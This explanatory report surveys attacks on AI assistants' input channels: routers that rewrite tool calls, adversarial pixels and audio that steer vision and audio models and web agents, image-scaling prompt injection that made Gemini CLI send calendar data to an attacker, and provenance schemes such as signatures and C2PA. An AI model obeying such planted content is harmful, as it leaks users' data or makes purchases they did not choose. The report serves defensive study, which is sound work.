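*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that approved lists and AI review of replies both assume that the reply came unchanged from the model company. Neither has the original reply for comparison, so these checks can flag a command that looks dangerous but cannot show whether the model or the router wrote it.

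### Replies that the model company signs

Liu and colleagues therefore propose that model companies sign their replies, much as email providers sign messages to show which domain sent them. The agent's software would check the signature before running any command. If a router had changed a signed part of the reply, the check would fail.

In Crosley's account, the signature would cover the model's name, the tool, the details of the tool call, the reason the model stopped writing, and a number the agent's software chose for that request. The number would prevent a router from reusing an old reply that carries a valid signature. The signature would stop the attack in which a router replaces a download address, and would also reveal if a different model from the same company had answered.

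These items do not include the ordinary text of an answer, so the company would have to sign that too before the parent could rely on what the assistant reported about the cooker. They do not include the request either. A router could add instructions to the developer's question, or change a fact in a page that the agent had fetched, and the company would correctly sign the model's reply to the altered request. To make such changes detectable, the company would also have to sign a fingerprint of the request it received, which the agent's software could check against the request it sent. Signing also does not prevent the theft of secrets, because the router reads them before the model replies.

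In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major model company that signed tool calls in this way, and in October Crosley still described the measure as missing. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a November study of commercial routers, found no such support in the ordinary interfaces it tested. Developers cannot add the signatures themselves because only the model company can vouch for what its model produced.

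Xie and colleagues instead propose running the router in a sealed area of a processor that the router's operator cannot inspect. The agent's software would verify the seal before sending anything. This could protect secrets and requests as well as replies, without waiting for model companies to act. But router operators would have to adopt it, and a dishonest one would do so only if customers refused to use unsealed routers.

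### How typical these routers are

The figure of nine in 428 describes Liu and colleagues' sample, not all routers. Crosley notes that most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities, where people often buy access because they cannot easily get it directly. The study left out private and corporate routers and did not test well-known services such as OpenRouter. Two widely available open-source templates account for most of the free routers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports 1.25 million downloads for one of them, New API. But using the template does not make a router malicious, so its popularity is weak evidence of how many operators are malicious.

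Wu and colleagues studied a market closer to the one an individual developer in the United States would use. They tested 20 services that had English-language sites, accepted cards or PayPal and required a deposit of no more than $15. Each service offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Half charged less than the model companies, and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers screened 3,332 replies to requests for code and setup advice and found no confirmed malicious additions.

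This result is reassuring about crude tampering with written answers, but it is not strong evidence that commercial routers are safer than those in the earlier study. If 9 in 428 services were malicious, a sample of 20 would contain none about two-thirds of the time. Even a share of one in seven could plausibly produce a clean sample of this size. The test also used separate requests rather than a working agent, so a router that rewrote only tool calls would have had little to rewrite.

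Four of the same services also returned tool calls in response to Claude Opus 5 requests that had explicitly disabled tools. One service returned 24 of the 30 calls, and none appeared when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The official interfaces returned none in either round. The researchers could not tell whether the routers had added the calls or the models had made them despite the restriction. In either case, an agent can protect itself by rejecting any call that its own request did not allow.

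Five services also reported far more input than the customer had sent. For one question that the official interface counted as 36 tokens, three of them reported more than 4,400. The extra tokens could be roughly 3,000 words of hidden instructions, which every customer's model would have read without the customer's knowledge, or the services may have changed how they count tokens without adding any text. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that service charged customers for the extra tokens.

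Some services gave worse answers than the model they advertised. In the first round, Wu and colleagues found differences from the official answers at seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the other ten, though the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. At one cheap service, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official interface. A service that charged the official price passed the first round, but in the second its GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated past events as if they had not happened yet, possibly because some requests went to an older model. Changed instructions or settings can also lower accuracy, so the researchers do not accuse any service of substituting a model.

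Many companies avoid outside routers by running their own, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. They don't have to trust an unknown operator, but an intruder could still compromise the router. In March 2026 attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, which gave them access to every request and reply on affected systems. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* follows Liu and colleagues in saying that the attackers tricked the system into installing the wrong package, while Crosley traces the attack to a stolen publishing credential. In August LiteLLM's developers disclosed a separate flaw that had already been fixed. It had let anyone with an account on a company's router make the router send the company's model credentials to an address of their choice.

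## Altered images and sound

Altered images and sound are harder to inspect than a command that a router has rewritten, because a person and a model can get quite different things from the same file. In laboratory tests, altered pictures that look almost ordinary have determined what an agent did in more than 90% of trials. Most of these tests required full access to the model's parameters, and the alterations worked much less often on unrelated models. A few tests used commercial products, but all the evidence comes from researchers' experiments, not from attacks on the public.

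### How a model takes in a picture

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue. A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. Its software usually resizes the picture first. A vision encoder then divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents what it shows. Another component converts these lists into the form the model uses for words, so the model can process text and picture together. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out that many models reuse existing encoders and may inherit their weaknesses.

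A person hardly notices if thousands of pixels change shade slightly. An encoder combines all the pixels, so many tiny changes that push the result in the same direction can have a large total effect. A picture 512 pixels wide and 512 high contains 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose, as a simplification, that each number counts equally towards some score. Random changes would mostly cancel out, and their typical total would be about 887 times the size of one change (887 is roughly the square root of 786,432). Coordinated changes would total 786,432 times the size of one change, or about 887 times the effect of equally faint random noise. Real encoders are far more complicated, but this is roughly why a model can handle a grainy photograph and still fail on a pattern designed for it.

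To design such a pattern, an attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the result, which they can calculate from the model's parameters. The parameters of open models are public. Against a closed model, an attacker usually has to design the pattern on open models and hope that it also works on the closed one.

### Writing, pixels and resized copies

A picture can also mislead a model without any such pattern if it contains writing, such as a false model number on a photograph of a pressure cooker. A person can read this writing too, unless it is very small or faint. Magnifying altered pixels reveals no writing. *SnapGuard* (2026), a study of agents that work from screenshots, makes the same distinction between altered pixels and explicit instructions on a page.

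A service can also cause the model to see something different from what the user sees by shrinking or compressing a picture before passing it on. Writing that nobody could see in the original may be legible in the copy the model receives.

### Pictures that change when a service shrinks them

Shrinking a picture replaces each group of pixels with a single pixel, which discards fine detail. This can turn a fine pattern into something else, much as a striped shirt can shimmer on television. The security company Trail of Bits used this effect to make instructions appear only in the shrunken copy that the model received (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025).

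In its main demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The assistant could do this without asking because the researchers had connected it to other services using a default configuration that approved every action automatically. The company also demonstrated the problem on Gemini's website and API, Google's Vertex AI, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent product.

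Trail of Bits had to work out how each product shrank pictures and tailor the attack to that method, but it did not need the models' parameters. The attack therefore depends more on the resizing software than on the model. The company's post gives no success rates and includes no reply from Google or Genspark, so it is good evidence that the attack was possible in 2025 but not of how reliable it was.

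Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report in *Chameleon* that a related attack, which revised its pictures according to the target model's responses, succeeded in 84.5% of cases, compared with 32.1% for pictures that stayed the same.

A more recent test suggests that the amount of shrinking matters a great deal. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 300 512-by-512-pixel pictures and showed them at full size and at smaller sizes to four closed models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. A picture counted as a success if the model could report the hidden instruction from the small copy but not from the original.

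| Width and height of the copy | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The team did not need access to the closed models, because it had selected the training pictures with an open model. But it shrank the pictures itself, and it describes the 64-pixel setting as a stress test, not as the size that deployed models use. The figures also measure whether a model could read the instruction when asked what text it saw, not whether it obeyed. When the team tested the pictures on web agents, they changed what the agent did in only about 4% of trials.

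### Altered pixels on an agent's screen

Many agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and choosing where to click or what to type. Three teams, each with full access to the model's parameters, altered part of what such agents see.

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that control a Windows computer using Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models. The researchers altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a picture on a social media page. An attack counted as successful only if the model wrote, word for word, a program the researchers had chosen, such as one that opened a particular website. Patches designed for one screen and one user request always worked on that combination. They worked 31% to 100% of the time with new requests on the same screen, but never on other screens. Patches designed using 12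 tasks and 12 screen layouts also worked on new tasks and layouts.

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, later renamed WebInject, by someone who controls a whole web page, as its owner or an intruder. Code in the page slightly changes its colours so that an agent clicks on a point the attacker has chosen. The team tested five open models on real and computer-generated pages, and designed each alteration for one page, request and action. A content delivery network could also add such code.

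The third attacker controlled much less. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), Han, Li and colleagues altered a single picture, such as a product photograph or a tutor's portrait. They ran 2,250 tasks on a test shop and 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and swapped the pictures inside their own browser without uploading any altered ones. They used only tasks in which the agent had previously chosen a different item, and counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked on the attacker's item.

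| Study | Success on the models it was designed for | Success on other models | After ordinary processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aichberger and colleagues | 75% to 100% on new tasks and layouts | Failed on a fourth Llama 3.2 model | Worked after the agent resized the screenshot; recompression not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | 96.3% to 97.5% | Closed models not tested | Worked after the monitor's colour conversion and the agent's resizing |
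| Han and colleagues | 91.9% | 81% to 94% on close relatives, 4.5% to 24% on other families | 75.2% after JPEG compression |

The results on other models differ partly because the attacks had different goals. A patch that must make a model write a whole program leaves little room for error, while a product photograph only has to sway the model's choice among a few items. This may be why Han and colleagues' pictures often worked on related models and Aichberger and colleagues' patch did not.

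Aichberger and colleagues argue that if these agents became as popular as chatbots, a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of computers. But the agent that sees a patch also has to run on one of the models the patch was designed for. Their patches would be a serious danger to a company that ran one of those open models on every employee's computer, but probably only a small danger to people using other models.

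The altered product photograph is also worrying because it gives the agent no instruction and the resulting action looks legitimate. If the parent asks an agent to buy a replacement cooker, it buys the wrong cooker. A defence that searches for planted instructions reduced the attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 86.5%, and one that looks for risky actions did not reduce it at all. CaMeL would not necessarily help either, because the user did ask for a purchase.

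The attack succeeded less often when the picture was small. On a site for home services, where listings often have small thumbnails, it succeeded against one of the agents 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. All the models in the study were open, and most were several generations old. Before publication, Han and colleagues told the developers of SeeAct, one of the agents they tested, about the weakness.

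### Closed models

Most tests on closed models have had the simpler goal of making the model describe a different picture from the one a person sees. This is content falsification, since the picture contains no instruction. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes a picture of a panda that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog. The researchers uploaded the pictures through the companies' ordinary websites, so the alterations survived whatever processing those sites apply. These were selected examples, so they don't show how often such a picture would work.

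Reported success rates vary widely. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the best method succeeded only 3.3% to 15% of the time on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

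Scoring probably accounts for much of this difference. The lower figures use a strict standard, counting only answers that scored at least 0.9 for similarity to what the attacker wanted, so they can leave out descriptions that are wrong but less similar. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, models given an altered picture of a bird described metallic or scissor-like features. Such an answer would mislead the user even if it didn't serve the attacker's purpose.

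Newer models are not consistently safer. Claude 4.7 did slightly worse than Claude 4.6, while *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small versions of GPT-5 more robust than small versions of GPT-4.1. All these models now have successors, which may behave differently. The tests measured the models' descriptions, and making a closed model carry out a chosen action is considerably harder.

### Sound that carries instructions

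Models that process audio have a similar weakness. Older voice assistants first turned speech into text, but many newer models take in the sound directly. Their software measures features of the recording, such as its pitch and loudness over time, and either passes these measurements to the language model or replaces them with the nearest entries in a fixed list of sound tokens.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings of speech, music and other sounds so that models would follow hidden instructions. The attacker in their study could change a recording, such as an online video or a contribution to a meeting, but could not see or change what the user asked about it. They tested 13 open models with user requests that had not been used to design the recordings. Average success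 rates ranged from 79% to 96% across different kinds of misbehaviour, which included refusing the user's request, giving false information and sending calendar entries to a stranger.

Attacks on one model, SpeechGPT, succeeded much less often, at rates of 15% to 42%. It has only 1,000 distinct sound tokens, compared with more than 16,000 for two similar models, and the researchers think this made it harder to steer. Using fewer distinct tokens also discards more of the original sound, which would be a serious drawback as a defence.

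The team then tried recordings on three commercial voice models, two from Mistral and one from Microsoft, using only their ordinary interfaces. It had designed the recordings on open models that were versions or close relatives of the commercial ones. The recordings made the models misuse tools in 41% to 65% of trials. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the team chose recordings that had already worked on the open models. The attack still transferred poorly between unrelated model families. Chen and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies.

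The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title may be too strong, because the researchers judged the quality of the alterations with computed scores, not human listeners. The alterations resemble the echo of a room, so a listener might well hear them but would have little reason to suspect them.

Most defences did badly. Warning the model about planted instructions made little difference in most cases. Asking it to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks. A detector that measured the model's attention to the recording caught 93%, but only 69% after the attacker adapted. It also needs access to the model's internal workings.

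### When a platform re-encodes every upload

Social networks, shops and messaging services often store smaller, compressed copies of the pictures people upload. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which often includes pixel alterations. Making these copies can therefore protect AI systems by accident. Navot's altered advertisements, for example, stopped working when the page displayed them at a different resolution.

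The protection is weaker against more robust alterations. JPEG compression reduced the success of Han and colleagues' pictures by only about a fifth, and slight blurring by a tenth. Strong random noise cut their success rate to 45.7%, but it also lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 58.5%, which would make AI agents far less useful to a shop's honest customers.

An attacker who knows how a service processes pictures can also design alterations to survive that processing. Wang and colleagues found this with monitors, whose colour settings change the pixel values in a screenshot. Alterations that ignored this conversion never worked, while those that allowed for it worked about 97% of the time. If a platform processes every upload the same way, the attacker has only one process to allow for. Processing is more likely to protect against alterations if the attacker doesn't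 know where the picture will end up, or if the picture passes through several services on the way.

Re-encoding becomes a weak point when an attack depends on it. The pictures from Trail of Bits had no legible instructions until a product shrank them. A platform that shrinks every picture would complete such an attack for each AI system that received the smaller copy. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that tiny thumbnails are riskier than moderately reduced pictures, at least when the attacker has not tailored the picture to one service's software. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a conference talk abstract, extends the concern to audio conversion and other preparatory steps. Re-encoding can also remove credentials that record where a picture came from.

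None of this protects against the platform itself. A hostile operator, or an intruder in the platform's systems, could alter pictures after compression, so the compression would not remove the changes. Either could also reach every AI reader that uses the platform, while the attackers in most of these studies controlled one picture, recording or page. None of the experiments described here tested such an operator.

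Trail of Bits recommends that AI products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, failing that, show users the exact picture the model receives. It considers confirmation before sensitive actions more important, because it helps however an instruction reached the model. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing what a model reads in the same picture at several sizes. This cut the success rate of their attack from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15% when the attacker had adapted once to the defence. It rejected none of the harmless pictures in the test.

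### What a person can check

Altered pixels and sound contain no written instruction to search for, unlike web pages with hidden text. Somebody who suspects hidden text on a page can fairly easily find the instruction in the page's code and read it. This is how researchers could count planted instructions on the open web and sort them by purpose.

| Alteration | What a person notices at first | What closer inspection can reveal |
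|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page | Usually nothing | The full instruction |
| Writing in a picture | The writing, if it is large and clear enough | The full message |
| Writing that appears after shrinking | An ordinary or slightly odd picture | The full message, but only in the model's copy |
| Altered pixels | An ordinary or slightly grainy picture | Differences from the original, but not their purpose |
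| Altered sound | Perhaps a slight echo | Differences from the original, but not their purpose |

A preview of the model's copy works well against the third row but does not help against the last two. If an altered photograph made the parent's agent prefer one cooker, the parent could enlarge the picture and still see only a cooker. WebInject is a partial exception because it needs extra code in the page, which an inspector might find even if they learned nothing from the changed colours.

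Testing the file on several unrelated models might produce different results, since alterations often fail outside the model family they were designed for. But results also differ for ordinary pictures, and matching results would not prove that a file was clean. Comparing the file with the original would show whether someone had changed it, but the person asking the assistant rarely has the original.

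## Proving where content came from

A publisher can attach a digital signature to what it publishes, so that readers can check for changes without being sent the original. Almost every website now uses signatures to prove its identity when someone connects to it. Schemes that sign the content itself also exist, but few publishers use them for web pages, and there is no public record of a major AI assistant or crawler checking these content signatures before using a page.

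### How a signature exposes a changed price

Suppose the consumer magazine's page says that the shop will refund $68 for the recalled pressure cooker, and a delivery network changes this to $48. Before publishing the page, the magazine's software calculated the page's fingerprint, or hash, a short number worked out from the whole text, and used a secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can make one.

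The steps below use RSA, an older signing method, with very small numbers. The toy fingerprint is the remainder after dividing the price by 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7.

1. The magazine divides 68 by 33, which leaves 2. This is the fingerprint.
2. It raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33, which leaves 29. This is the signature, and the magazine sends it with the page.
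3. The delivery network changes the price to $48 and passes on the page with the signature.
4. The parent's assistant raises 29 to the power of 3, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33, which leaves 2. The magazine must have signed a page with the fingerprint 2.
5. The assistant divides the new price, 48, by 33, which leaves 15. The fingerprints don't match, so the check fails.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret key by trial and error, and a price of $35 would have the same fingerprint as $68. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. SHA-256, a fingerprint in common use, depends on every character of the text and has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an altered page has practically no chance of matching by luck.

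The assistant also needs the magazine's real public key. If the network could pass off its own key as the magazine's, it could sign the $48 page itself. Certificates are meant to prevent this, but they don't help if the magazine has given the network a key that readers accept.

### Connections and scripts

Encrypted connections are by far the most common use of signatures on the web. HTTP Archive's *Security* found that more than 98.8% of requests from mobile pages used an encrypted connection in 2025. At the start of the connection, the server signs a message to prove that it is authorized to answer for the address, and the browser or other fetching software checks the signature. The two sides then use shared secret keys to detect changes to the data in transit.

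As Backman, Richer and Sporny point out in *HTTP Message Signatures* (2024), this protects only one connection at a time, so a delivery network can still change the price between connections. Because both sides hold the same keys, the assistant also could not prove afterwards which price it had received.

Subresource Integrity protects scripts and style files that a page loads, often from another company's server. The website's developer writes the expected fingerprint of each file into the page, and the browser refuses to use a file that doesn't match. HTTP Archive found Subresource Integrity on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages, about 2.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. One Google server accounted for about a third of the protected scripts, so much of the adoption may come from developers copying ready-made code that already includes a fingerprint.

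The page's own text has no such protection, and a network that alters the page can also alter the fingerprints in it. Fixed fingerprints also don't work for scripts that legitimately change, such as those from polyfill.io. A newer feature lets the page name a public key instead, and the browser then accepts any version of the script signed with the matching secret key. *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2025) records that Chrome's developers approved the feature for Chrome 141. The feature would have stopped the polyfill.io attack only if the sale had not included the secret key.

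### Attempts to sign whole pages

Signed HTTP Exchanges came closest to what the parent's assistant needs. The publisher signed a page together with its address, so a browser could confirm that the page was unaltered, whichever server had delivered it. Each signature was valid for at most seven days, according to Hempenius and Mullins in *Signed Exchanges (SXGs)*. Chrome and closely related browsers checked these signatures, but *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)*, on the site Can I use, lists no support in Firefox or Safari.

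The scheme has almost disappeared. Cloudflare disabled it in October 2025 and has since ended support (Cloudflare, 2026). Google Trust Services, Google's certificate business, said in its July notice that it would stop issuing the special certificates around 30 September 2026 because the standard "was not widely adopted". The scheme's main attraction had been speed, since Google Search could load a signed page before the user clicked on it, saving 300 to 400 milliseconds on average.

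Even when signed exchanges worked, they might not have exposed a dishonest delivery network. Cloudflare's *Enable Automatic Signed Exchange* required customers to let Cloudflare manage their certificates. Cloudflare could then presumably have signed an altered page, and the browser would have accepted it.

HTTP Message Signatures, a standard by Backman and colleagues, is more flexible. The sender of a web request or reply chooses which parts to sign, and other servers can rearrange the technical headers without breaking the signature. The standard does not cover the page's text directly, so the sender has to put a fingerprint of the text in a header and sign that header. The magazine could sign its pages this way with a key that its delivery network does not hold. However, each use of the standard needs its own rules on what to sign and where to find the keys, and publishers have no widely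 adopted rules for ordinary pages.

The most active use of the standard in 2026 is for AI readers to prove their identity to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that crawlers and agents sign their requests. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI already signs its agents' requests, and the delivery networks Cloudflare and Akamai check the signatures. Signed requests help honest sites recognise genuine agents, but give the agent no information about the page it gets back. They could even make cloaking more precise, because a dishonest site could be surer that only an AI was seeing the false version.

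Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal, Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT). A website that opts in publishes fingerprints of its code in a public log, and the browser rejects any code from the site whose fingerprint is not in the log. Mozilla is working on WAICT with Cloudflare, Meta and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, and has an early prototype in a test version of Firefox.

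WAICT is meant to protect applications such as encrypted messengers, where one altered script could expose a user's messages. It covers only the code that runs in the browser, so a delivery network could still change the words of a recall list. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a broader, web-wide standard for declaring where content came from, what it derives from and how much human oversight it had. Such a declaration would need a trustworthy signature to protect against a channel operator.

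### Content Credentials

Pictures, video and sound have a better-supported scheme called Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The camera, editing program or AI company signs a record that can show which camera took a picture, whether an AI system made it, and how it was edited. Checking software tests the signature and looks for the signer's certificate authority on a list of trusted ones, which C2PA (2025) now maintains through a programme for certifying products.

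9to5Google reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones add credentials to every photo taken in the built-in camera app. OpenAI and Google also add them to AI-generated images. New laws are likely to increase their use, since the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942 both require machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content (*AI Identity*, 2026). But those laws are about whether AI made something, so a company could comply fully without giving anyone a way to tell whether a channel had altered the magazine's photograph of the cooker.

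C2PA has also extended the scheme to text. docs.rs' *c2pa-html* describes storing a web page's credentials inside the page or at a linked address. For plain text, the specification stores them in invisible characters. Constable and Hadley's *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (2026) brought this choice to the attention of the committee that maintains the Unicode text standard. Software that removes invisible characters to protect a model from hidden instructions would probably remove these credentials too.

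Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, carried out the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA and found serious weaknesses:

- A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Another certified tool called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
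- The Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location outside the signed part of the file. The researchers changed the location, and a certified tool displayed the false one without a warning.
- Someone can replace the trusted timestamp on a file without breaking the signature, so a checking tool may show the wrong date.
- An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed.

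The underlying cryptography is sound. The faults come from how the specification uses it, so they can be fixed. Version 2.3 adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, adopted no more. Until the faults are fixed, Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The contradictory results would be a particular problem for AI systems, because two assistants with different checking software could reach opposite conclusions about the same photograph.

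### What AI assistants check

Gemini can read a picture's Content Credentials for signed-in users, and Google's search tools offer a similar check when someone asks about an image, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. OpenAI has a public page where people can upload a single file to check, but OpenAI says the check detects only signals from the company's own tools. Developers can also run OpenAI's check from their own software.

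All these tools are for people who already have a question about a file. None of the companies says that its assistant checks the credentials of every picture it finds on a web page before using it in an answer. If OpenAI's tool finds no signal, that proves little, because the picture could have come from an ordinary camera or another company's model, or lost its credentials on the way.

For web pages, the nearest precedent is Google Search, which collected signed exchanges when publishers offered them. Hempenius and Mullins say that it ranked and indexed the signed version of a page no differently, so leaving pages unsigned did not hurt a publisher's rankings. An AI assistant today has little choice but to accept unsigned pages too, because so few pages carry a signature on their text that it would have almost nothing to read if it rejected the rest.

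Agents also discard some of what they already know about where content came from. A browser tracks which website each part of a page came from, but an agent usually gives its model the whole page as one screenshot or block of text. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes INTACT, a system that records the origin of each element, shows the elements to the model one at a time and asks the user before acting on third-party content. The browser's own records were not accurate enough for this. On 1,270 real pages, they wrongly listed the site itself as the source of 58.7% of the elements that INTACT traced to third parties. Showing the elements separately disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

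INTACT could help an agent tell an advertisement from the recall list beside it. But it doesn't use a signature from the publisher, so if a delivery network changed the list, INTACT would probably treat the changes as the magazine's own words.

### Four tests

The table shows how each scheme would handle four situations. "Page signature" means the publisher signs the text with a key that its delivery network does not hold, which HTTP Message Signatures would allow.

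| Scheme | A delivery network alters the page | The publisher signs a falsehood | An honest service converts the content | A channel withholds the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | Missed | Missed | No false alarm | Missed |
| Subresource Integrity | Missed | Missed | False alarm if a protected script changes | Missed |
| Page signature | Caught, if the reader expects a signature | Missed | False alarm | Missed |
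| WAICT | Caught for code, missed for text | Missed | False alarm if the code changes | Missed |
| Content Credentials | Caught for signed files that keep their credentials | Missed | False alarm, unless the converter adds its own credential | Missed |

If a network altered the refund price, the page would fail the signature check, but the network could also remove the signature. The assistant would then have an unsigned page, like nearly every other page it reads. It would notice the missing signature only if it had already learned, from a source the network doesn't control, that the magazine signs everything. WAICT solves this problem for code by having the browser remember which sites have opted in and treat missing proof as a failure. No comparable rule is in use for text.

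Signatures don't protect against a publisher's own falsehoods. If the cooker's manufacturer signed a page falsely saying that there had been no recall, the page would pass every check. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the same point about C2PA, whose signatures show that a record is unchanged and which key signed it, but not that the record is true. Unlike an encrypted connection, a signature does leave evidence that makes it harder for the manufacturer to deny later that it published the claim.

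Conversion causes the opposite problem, making the check fail when nobody has done anything wrong. For example, Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents would break a signature on the original page by removing the page's code and menus. Google Cloud likewise warns that, under Content Credentials, any change made with a tool that doesn't support C2PA counts as tampering. Backman and colleagues consider it impractical to define in general which changes to a message are safe, since that depends on what the message is for.

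There are three ways around this. The magazine could sign the plain-text version as well, which means producing it without the network's help. The converter could sign its own output and record what it started from, but then the reader has to trust the converter. Or the AI company could fetch the original page, check the signature and then convert the page. The last option is the safest and still gives the model a short text, though the AI company has to download and convert the full page itself.

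Withholding is the hardest of the four. If a network removed the cooker from a signed list, the list's fingerprint would change and the check would fail. But if the network reported that the page did not exist, there would be no signature to check. The network could also deliver an old copy. Suppose the magazine added the cooker on Tuesday, and Monday's list had a signature valid for seven days. The network could keep sending Monday's list until the following Monday, and the list would still pass the check. Signatures that expired sooner would narrow this gap, but the magazine would have to sign its pages more often.

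### Should publishers sign their pages?

The best argument for signing is that a single check detects changes made in any channel between the publisher and the reader. It works whether a delivery network, a retrieval collection or a router changed the price. It also works when the change is plausible, contains no instruction and appears only to AI readers, all of which make changes hard to detect in other ways. Unlike a model's resistance to planted instructions, the check doesn't become less reliable when an attacker tries more often.

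AI readers could also adopt it more easily than people. A handful of companies run the most popular assistants, and their software could check signatures without users having to understand them. The spread of encrypted connections shows how quickly a few companies can change the web. In August 2015, 62,043 of the million most popular sites automatically sent visitors to an encrypted version. Helme (2026) found 658,038 doing so in June 2026. HTTP Archive partly credits browser makers, which began trying encrypted connections first and often warning users when none was available.

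Signed exchanges are a less encouraging precedent. Publishers didn't adopt them widely, despite Google's support, free tools and a measurable gain in speed. Browser makers could push websites towards encryption because unencrypted sites looked unsafe to visitors. But an assistant that warned about every unsigned page today would warn about nearly all pages, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

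The calculations take little computing power, but managing the keys takes more work. The magazine would have to keep its secret key away from the delivery network, replace it if someone stole it, and sign each new version of a page. Many small publishers would probably ask their hosting company or delivery network to do this. Their signatures would then protect readers from tampering in later channels, such as routers, but not from tampering by the company that held the key.

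Small publishers could also suffer if assistants preferred signed pages. A local newspaper without technical staff might lose readers to the Pravda network, whose operators could easily automate signing. Assistants should therefore treat a signature as evidence that a page is unaltered and judge the publisher's reliability separately.

Personalised pages are harder to sign. A shop that shows each customer different prices would have to sign every version as it produced it, which is why signed exchanges worked best for visitors who were not logged in. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because recall lists, drug dose tables and software manuals are usually the same for everyone. One altered number in these pages could do serious harm, so they would be a sensible place to start.

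The remaining objection is that people will take "signed" to mean "true". Golaszewski and colleagues say that promotional material for C2PA has already overstated what it can do, and they worry that policymakers and the public will trust it too much. An assistant could reduce this risk by stating only what the signature supports, such as "The magazine signed this list on Monday and nobody has changed it since." From that, the parent can also tell that the list would be missing a recall announced on Tuesday.

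## Comparing what different readers and sources report

Hardly any web pages have signed text, so an assistant that doubts a page has to compare it with something else. It can compare its own copy with one that another visitor received, the text in a file with what a person would see on the page, or the page's claims with those of other sources. These checks don't need the publisher's help, but each can fail if an adversary controls both sides of the comparison.

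### Fetching one page as several visitors

Search engines had to deal with cloaking long before AI assistants existed. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Cloak of Visibility*, studied websites that showed Google's crawler a harmless page and sent people to scams. A site that deceives AI readers does the reverse, but the same test can expose both, because it looks for any suspicious difference between versions. Their system worked in four steps:

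1. It fetched each page as 11 different visitors, which ranged from Google's own crawler to a phone on a mobile network, and did so three times for each.
2. It measured how much the copies differed in their text, code, pictures, layout and redirections.
3. It compared the differences between visitors with the differences between one visitor's repeated fetches, because a news page can change within minutes for everyone.
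4. A program trained on labelled examples decided whether the remaining differences looked like cloaking.

The system correctly classified 95.5% of 94,946 web addresses. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of honest pages and missed 18% of cloaked ones.

Those rates would be less impressive on the open web, because about a fifth of the test pages came from shops labelled as cloaked. If only one page in 1,000 were cloaked, then out of 100,000 pages the system would catch 82 of the 100 cloaked ones and wrongly flag about 900 uncloaked ones, so only about one warning in 12 would be correct.

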